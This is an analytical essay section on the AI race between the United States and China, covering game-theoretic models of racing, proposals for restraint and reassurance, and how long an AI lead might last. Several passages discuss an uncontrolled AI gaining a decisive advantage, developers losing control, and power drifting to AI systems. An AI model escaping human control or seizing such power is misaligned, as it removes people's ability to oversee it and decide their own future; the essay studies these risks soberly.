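Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, ask a narrower question: when would two countries choose to race at all? Each country develops AI either cautiously or at an accelerated pace, and exactly one of them gets AGI first. The first country receives A and the other receives B. If either accelerates, both suffer an expected harm of c, which covers accidents, misuse and war. If only one country accelerates, the cautious one has a probability x, below one half, of coming first. A country gains by accelerating against a cautious rival if

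(0.5 − x) × (A − B) > c

Suppose A is 100, B is 40 and x is 0.2, so the left side is 18. The table shows the payoffs for two values of c.

| Choices | Expected harm of 10 | Expected harm of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Both cautious | 70 each | 70 each |
| One accelerates | 78 for the accelerating country, 42 for the other | 58 for the accelerating country, 22 for the other |
| Both accelerate | 60 each | 40 each |

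When the harm is 10, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by accelerating, whatever the other does, so both end up with 60 although they could have had 70 if both had been cautious. When the harm is 30, a country that expects its rival to be cautious should be cautious too, so mutual caution is stable. But mutual acceleration is also stable, because a country that falls behind suffers the harm anyway.

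How much trust this requires depends on the payoffs. With a harm of 30, a country should choose caution only if it thinks its rival is more than 60% likely to do the same. Katzke and Futerman also think that states would prefer mutual restraint to racing if they could trust each other. In their illustration, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each side and a race is worth 1 to each, while a state that races alone gets 2 and leaves the other with nothing. With those payoffs, a likelihood of about 11% is enough. Their much greater optimism about cooperation therefore rests partly on the assumption that winning the race is worth very little.

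In the RAND model, convincing leaders that the first country to get AGI will gain a great deal raises A and makes a race more likely, while convincing them that racing endangers everyone raises c and makes caution easier to sustain. The warning about racing would work only if both governments accepted it and each knew that the other had. The case for racing would also be weaker if the second country had a large advantage because it could copy the first one's work at lower cost.

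Abraham and colleagues then let the countries choose again in each round until AGI arrives. If p is the probability that it does not arrive in a given round, and each country sticks to one strategy, mutual caution is stable when

((1 − p) / p) × [(0.5 − x) × (A − B) − c] < C − F

where C is what a country earns each round while both are cautious, and F is what it would earn by accelerating alone. With a harm of 10, the part in square brackets is 8. If p is 95%, caution has to pay only about 0.4 more per round than acceleration. If p is 50%, it has to pay 8 more. Cooperation therefore becomes harder as AGI gets closer, and AI that speeds up its own development could bring that point forward.

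Neither country can attack the other in this model. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) adds that possibility for the United States and China. In its first game, cooperation brings the most economic growth, but each side's best policy is to sabotage the other. New "wonder weapons", repeated play and the option of striking first all make the rivalry worse. Conditions for cooperation appear only when Root includes growing shared dangers, such as misuse or loss of control.

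The two RAND studies differ on repetition, which can help cooperation in Abraham and colleagues' model but worsens outcomes in Root's. Each result depends on the payoffs and choices built into the model, so neither is a forecast. Both studies suggest that shared danger is a better basis for cooperation than economic gain alone.

### The AGI Rideout proposal

*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends that the United States concentrate on avoiding disaster during the transition to AGI, whoever gets there first and however fast. The United States would make its AI industry more resilient, so that an attack would achieve less, and develop ways to counter rivals' AI-enabled weapons. The idea comes from the Cold War, when forces that could survive a first strike, such as missile submarines, made each side less afraid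 of a sudden attack.

The proposal doesn't require anyone to know when AGI will arrive. It also reduces the reward for being first, because a country that can withstand its rival's new weapons has less reason to panic about falling behind.

Protecting a leader's AI projects could alarm the states behind it. If a rival fears American dominance and knows that American data centres will be much harder to attack in three years, it has a reason to attack them sooner. Nuclear submarines were stabilising largely because both superpowers had them. Similarly, making American AI projects more resilient would probably reassure China more if China could also protect its own AI industry and nuclear forces.

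## Would a dominant AI actor keep the peace?

Suppose one actor gains a decisive strategic advantage without a war. That actor could be a state, a company or an AI system that nobody controls. Organski, Waltz and the other theorists wrote about states, so their ideas apply most directly to a government that gains this advantage.

| Position | What a state's dominance would bring | What could end it |
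|---|---|---|
| Balance of power | Resistance, or abuse if resistance is hopeless | Overreach by the leader, or a coalition that grows strong enough |
| Power transition | Peace, because no dissatisfied state could hope to win | A challenger that catches up |
| Hegemonic stability | Order, if the leader will pay for it | Costs that grow faster than the leader's income |
| Preventive war | Peace, while the leader feels secure | Signs that the leader is about to lose its lead |

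For Copeland, much would depend on how long the leader expected its advantage to last. Gilpin expected the costs of dominance to gradually weaken a hegemon. If AI systems could do the policing and fighting cheaply, that decline might slow or stop.

All of these predictions apply the theories to conditions outside their evidence. Even in the 1990s, Russia's ability to destroy American cities limited American power, and a decisive strategic advantage would remove that limit too.

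### The case for a single leader

The philosopher Nick Bostrom generalizes the idea in *What is a Singleton?* (2005), which defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent any threat to its own supremacy. A democratic world government could be a singleton, and so could a dictatorship, a superintelligent machine or even a moral code that everybody follows and enforces. Any of them would end the anarchy on which Waltz built his theory. States that cannot threaten each other have no need to balance, and fighting between them would resemble a civil war.

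Bostrom mainly argues that a singleton could solve problems that independent powers may be unable to solve. It could stop arms races, which are expensive even when they do not lead to war, and prevent a rush to colonise space that would use up resources belonging to everyone. But the problems he lists also include the danger that one state will gain a decisive technological lead and use it to harm the rest of humanity. He thought a singleton created before that happened might share the benefits more fairly. His argument therefore supports a negotiated world authority better than the winner of a race.

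In *The Free World Must Prevail* (2024), former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that the United States should win the race to superintelligence, because the leader will have a decisive military advantage and only American leadership offers a realistic way to limit the technology's spread. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) quotes the bargain he proposes. Once it is clear that the United States will win, it would promise not to interfere in the affairs of China and other rivals and would share the peaceful benefits. In return, the rivals would accept safety rules and limits on proliferation.

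This resembles Organski's advice to give potential challengers a stake in the order. But the United States would make its offer just as its rivals were losing bargaining power, so they would have to trust a promise they could not enforce. In 1946 the United States, then the only nuclear power, offered to put atomic energy under international control, but planned to keep its bombs until the controls were working. The Soviet Union refused and built its own bombs. Aschenbrenner could reply that the Soviet Union expected to catch up, whereas he assumes China would know it cannot.

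*Against Aschenbrenner*, a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that treating superintelligence as a matter of national security makes the dangerous world Aschenbrenner describes more likely. Chan made much the same criticism of the Thucydides Trap.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has argued that a group of democracies should hold the lead in AI. In a passage that Amadori and colleagues quote, he hopes they could turn AI superiority into a durable advantage and perhaps an "eternal 1991", a reference to the year the Soviet Union collapsed. He is less confident in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), where he calls it deeply unclear whether existing social and political systems are mature enough to wield such power.

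A coalition has the advantage that its members can restrain one another, at least if no member owns nearly all the chips and models. The comparison with 1991 is less encouraging, because the United States went on to fight several wars against small states, and China's growth eroded the American lead. Permanent dominance would require a lead that did not erode.

A dominant AI state could probably perform most of the tasks Kindleberger gave to a leader. If AI made its economy much larger, the state could afford to keep its market open, lend abroad and rescue foreign banks in a panic. The nearest equivalent to these tasks in AI would be enforcing safety rules, which protect every country whether or not it helps pay for enforcement. The leader could also use its strongest models to find flaws in widely used software and get them fixed before weaker models could exploit them.

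A company could find software flaws too, but it could not rescue the world's banks, because it cannot create dollars. Enforcing safety rules abroad would be hard even for a leading state, which would have to inspect other countries' data centres and shut down the ones that broke the rules, while nobody could make it obey the same rules at home.

### What the other states would lose

Bostrom recognised that a singleton makes everyone's future depend on a single authority. When one state among many becomes tyrannical, others can outcompete it or invade it, its people can leave, and reformers can point to better-run countries. A singleton would face none of these checks, and Bostrom thought that surveillance technology might make it permanent.

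Suppose any government has a 10% chance of turning tyrannical in a given century, and outside pressure ends a tyranny after 50 years on average. In a world of many states, about 5% of people live under tyranny at any time. If there is only one government and nothing can end its tyranny, the chance that everybody lives under tyranny is 41% after five centuries and 65% after ten. A well-designed singleton might be much less likely to become tyrannical, and Bostrom suggested that it could preserve a variety of societies within itself. But if one state became dominant by winning a race, the others would have no say in the singleton's design.

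Other great powers might not be satisfied with an order led by a dominant AI actor. In Organski's theory, the dominant power shares the benefits of its order because it needs other great powers' help. A state whose AI systems could do most of the work and fighting would need allies much less, so it would have less reason to share those benefits. Whether it still shared them would depend on its values, which might change at the next election.

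Power transition theorists could still expect peace, since the excluded states would be too weak to fight. But if the dominant actor's lead later shrank, those states would approach parity and have many grievances.

Gilpin's idea of prestige suggests another danger. States have usually learned who is strongest from a great war. A state that gained its lead peacefully, and partly in secret, might be much more powerful than its reputation suggested. Other governments might then refuse its demands because they doubted it could enforce them. It could remove their doubts by demonstrating a new weapon, but that would frighten the governments it wanted to reassure.

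Amadori and colleagues point out that the winner's own politics might also break down. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) examines a project in which the American government races to build advanced AI and take control of its development worldwide. The paper rates the risks of war, loss of control and lasting bad government as high, and the risk of misuse by malicious groups as low. It lists seven difficulties the project would have to overcome, from staying ahead of other countries to preventing a power grab at home. If the project had an independent 90% chance of overcoming each one, its chance of overcoming all seven would be about 48%.

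Barnett and Scher instead favour an international halt to advanced AI development. They acknowledge that a halt would also be difficult to arrange, so a supporter of the American project could reasonably ask for the same calculation for a halt.

### A company or an uncontrolled AI

Companies build the strongest models, so a company might reach the lead before any government. A dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic suggests that such a company would struggle to stay independent. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic challenged the designation in court, and the government argued that the company's ability to influence its models was a security risk.

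Anthropic refused the government's terms, which an ordinary supplier might not have dared to do. But it defended itself mainly with a lawsuit, and a company that relies on one country's courts, power stations and customers is not the highest authority there. Much stronger AI might change that, although the dispute suggests a government would step in well before a company became dominant.

Foreign governments might not distinguish between the company and the state. Google DeepMind built a program that plays the board game Go better than any human, and Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military researchers treated DeepMind's abilities as an extension of American state power.

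An uncontrolled AI would be further from what these theorists had in mind, because no human actor would be dominant. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) point out in *Against racing to AGI* that rapidly self-improving AI might open up a large lead, but would also make its developers more likely to lose control of it.

Bostrom thought a superintelligent machine could be a benign singleton, enforcing a few basic rules so discreetly that people hardly noticed it. Such a machine might well stop states from fighting. But theorists of hegemony predict a dominant state's behaviour from its need for trade, allies and taxes. A machine might need none of these from people, so whether it left them any say in their future would depend on its goals.

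Keeping control of the AI would not remove every danger. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also worry that whoever controls it could misuse it, that repeated shocks could break down institutions, and that power could gradually pass to AI systems that each do what their owners want. Better technical methods for making AI follow instructions would not by themselves solve any of these problems.

### Whether a leader could promise restraint

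A state approaching dominance would have good reason to promise not to threaten other states' survival. Patell and Guest call this a strategy of restraint and ask how the United States could make the promise believable. The United States would have to convince its rivals before its lead was complete, while they could still attack.

Governments can easily make promises they don't mean, so Patell and Guest consider costly signals. A government can tie its hands by staking something, such as its reputation, on keeping a promise. Or it can sink a cost by spending money now that it won't get back, whatever it does later.

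Suppose an aggressive government would gain 100 by dominating its rivals and lose 30 for breaking its promise not to. It would still come out 70 ahead. In Patell and Guest's basic model, the penalty works only if it is at least as large as the gain, here 100. Even then, it does not reveal which governments are aggressive, because aggressive and non-aggressive governments would both make the promise. A sunk cost of 100 does not work at all, because the money is gone whether or not the government keeps its promise. An aggressive government would pay, wait for its AI, and then break its word to gain the 100.

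Two problems make costly signals especially weak here. The power-shift problem is that the signal has to keep working after the state has become far stronger. A fine that would be ruinous today might be trivial to an economy ten times as large, and foreign disapproval matters less to a state that no longer needs anyone's cooperation. The type-shift problem is that the government's aims may change. Even if today's leaders are sincere, voters may replace them, or they may change their minds once they have more power.

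Foreclosure guarantees would make domination impossible instead of only discouraging it. The United States could commit to building only AI systems that cannot design decisive weapons, or that would refuse to do so even if the American government asked. Patell and Guest acknowledge that developers cannot yet make models refuse reliably. Rivals would also have to confirm that the United States had no secret systems, which might mean tracking large amounts of computing power there. Harmless-looking research could still lead to new weapons, and each AI system would have to build the same guarantee into any successor it helped create.

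Patell and Guest suggest writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that set out how AI models should behave. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic also points to a political obstacle, since a government that sees a developer's influence over its models as a security risk seems unlikely to accept a model that refuses government orders.

Congress could require the president to consult it before a first strike, but the wording would matter. A 2014 bill covered combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted, or were likely to last, more than a week. A quick attack by autonomous weapons might meet neither condition.

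Because ordinary promises are weak, Patell and Guest also make some more speculative proposals. The United States could house many of its AI chips in a country it did not control and use them remotely, so that the host could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its word. It could build weapons that fired only after an enemy attack, or data centres that lost power automatically if sensors detected an American first strike.

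The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran included a partly automatic penalty. UN sanctions would return after a complaint unless the Security Council voted to keep them suspended. But that agreement restrained a much weaker state. Patell and Guest think the United States is very unlikely to accept comparable limits on itself today.

Partial reassurance may be enough to prevent an attack. Suppose a rival would lose 100 if the leader dominated it and 20 in a preventive war that was sure to stop the leader. If the rival sees a 50% chance that the leader will gain a decisive advantage and a 50% chance that the leader would then abuse that advantage, its expected loss from waiting is 25, so it attacks. If the leader's promises cut the chance of abuse to 30%, the expected loss falls to 15 and the rival waits. A rival that expects to catch up needs reassurance only until it does.

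### How long a lead would last

In late 2026 the leading developers were close together. Epoch AI, a research group, combines many test results into a single score for each model. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported the October scores in *The Epoch Brief*, and Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) updated them in the November issue.

Other researchers measured how far open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, lag behind proprietary ones. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counted the days since a public proprietary model had first reached the same score. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, made a similar comparison for cybersecurity.

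| Comparison | Gap | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Google behind the joint leaders, Anthropic and OpenAI, October 2026 | 3 points (166 against 169) | Mantell and Stewart |
| OpenAI behind Anthropic, 11 November 2026 | 5 points (169 against 174) | Bogaart and colleagues |
| Best Chinese open-weight model behind the best public models, 3 December 2026 | 93 days | Raschka |
| Best American open-weight model behind the best public models, 3 December 2026 | 177 days | Raschka |
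| Best open-weight model behind the leaders in cybersecurity, October 2026 | 6–7 months | Barry |

Amadori and colleagues quote Anthropic's prediction, in a document for investors, that the companies with the best models of 2025–26 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch up. It is too early to judge that prediction, because it concerned later generations of models. It could also come true if the leaders pull away from everyone else together. But by November 2026, none of the three leaders had moved far ahead of the other two.

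All three companies are American, so the gap between countries is larger than the gap between the leading companies. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports an estimate by Mozilla that is close to Raschka's, and adds that the Chinese models are far cheaper to use. These comparisons cover only public models, and American companies may have stronger unreleased ones.

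The American advantage in hardware is much larger. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States since 2022, and about 10% to China. If two countries had equally good models, the one with seven times as much computing power could run roughly seven times as many copies of its model.

*An Exploration of AI and Power Transition Theory* (2026) argues that Organski's theory is well suited to AI because it explains power by population, economic output and political capacity, all of which AI may change. One of Organski's central arguments was that a small early industrialiser could do little about a latecomer's larger population. AI could alter this. If a country of 50 million people, each producing 100 units, added AI systems that did the work of another 150 million, its output would rise from 5,000 million units to 20,000 million. A latecomer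 with 200 million people and no AI would then have to produce 100 units per person to match it, instead of 25.

The latecomer could add AI workers too, so the country with more chips and electricity would have the advantage. The paper's argument is conceptual, and testing it would require a measure of power that includes AI. CINC would capture little of AI beyond the electricity that data centres use.

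Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that a small lead in AI would be decisive. They imagine AI advancing through numbered levels, and suggest that a country at level 30 might dominate one at level 15 but not one at level 29. Leads may also be hard to extend. If each improvement takes more computing power than the last, catching up is easier than pulling ahead. And a follower can train its own model on answers from the leader's model.

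A follower can also steal the leader's model. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe a five-level security scale on which only the top level protects a company against the best-resourced governments. They put AI companies at level two or three in 2025, and thought a few months of quick fixes would be very unlikely to raise the companies' security to level four or five. A thief still needs chips to run a stolen model, so theft would narrow the gap in the quality of two countries' AI more than the gap in how much AI each can run.

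People who expect a lasting lead reply that once AI does most AI research, a small lead will grow faster than anyone can copy it. This could happen even if another country stole a new model every three months, because that country would still be up to three months behind, and if progress were fast enough, that gap might be decisive. The leader would then know that the next theft could erase its advantage, and Copeland would expect a leader in that position to consider using force.

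Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum conclude that racing is not worth the risk. In one of their illustrations, each country gets 3 if neither races and 1 if both do. If only one races, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. A country never does worse by racing in this example, since it gets 3 either way if its rival holds back, and 1 instead of 0 if its rival races. Their conclusion therefore depends on their further argument that a country can make its rival less likely to race, through its own restraint, enforceable agreements or deterrence.

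Even a country that stayed ahead would find it hard to keep dangerous abilities to itself. In tests by Epoch AI, which Bogaart and colleagues describe, the Chinese open-weight model GLM 5.3 built working attacks on six recent versions of Firefox, for about $1,000 each, by studying security fixes that had not yet reached users. The researchers could not repeat the result with Chrome. A dominant state could not recall such a model once people had downloaded it. If Barry's estimate of the lag holds, the state would have about half a year to prepare after its own models gained a new ability to attack computers and before that ability became available to everyone.

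Cheap models may also weaken a leader's influence over other countries. Williams (2026), in *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership*, warns that the American focus on the most advanced models could be losing ground to a cheaper, open alternative. If most countries ran their businesses and public services on Chinese models, the United States could have the strongest AI in the world and still have trouble getting those countries to follow its rules.
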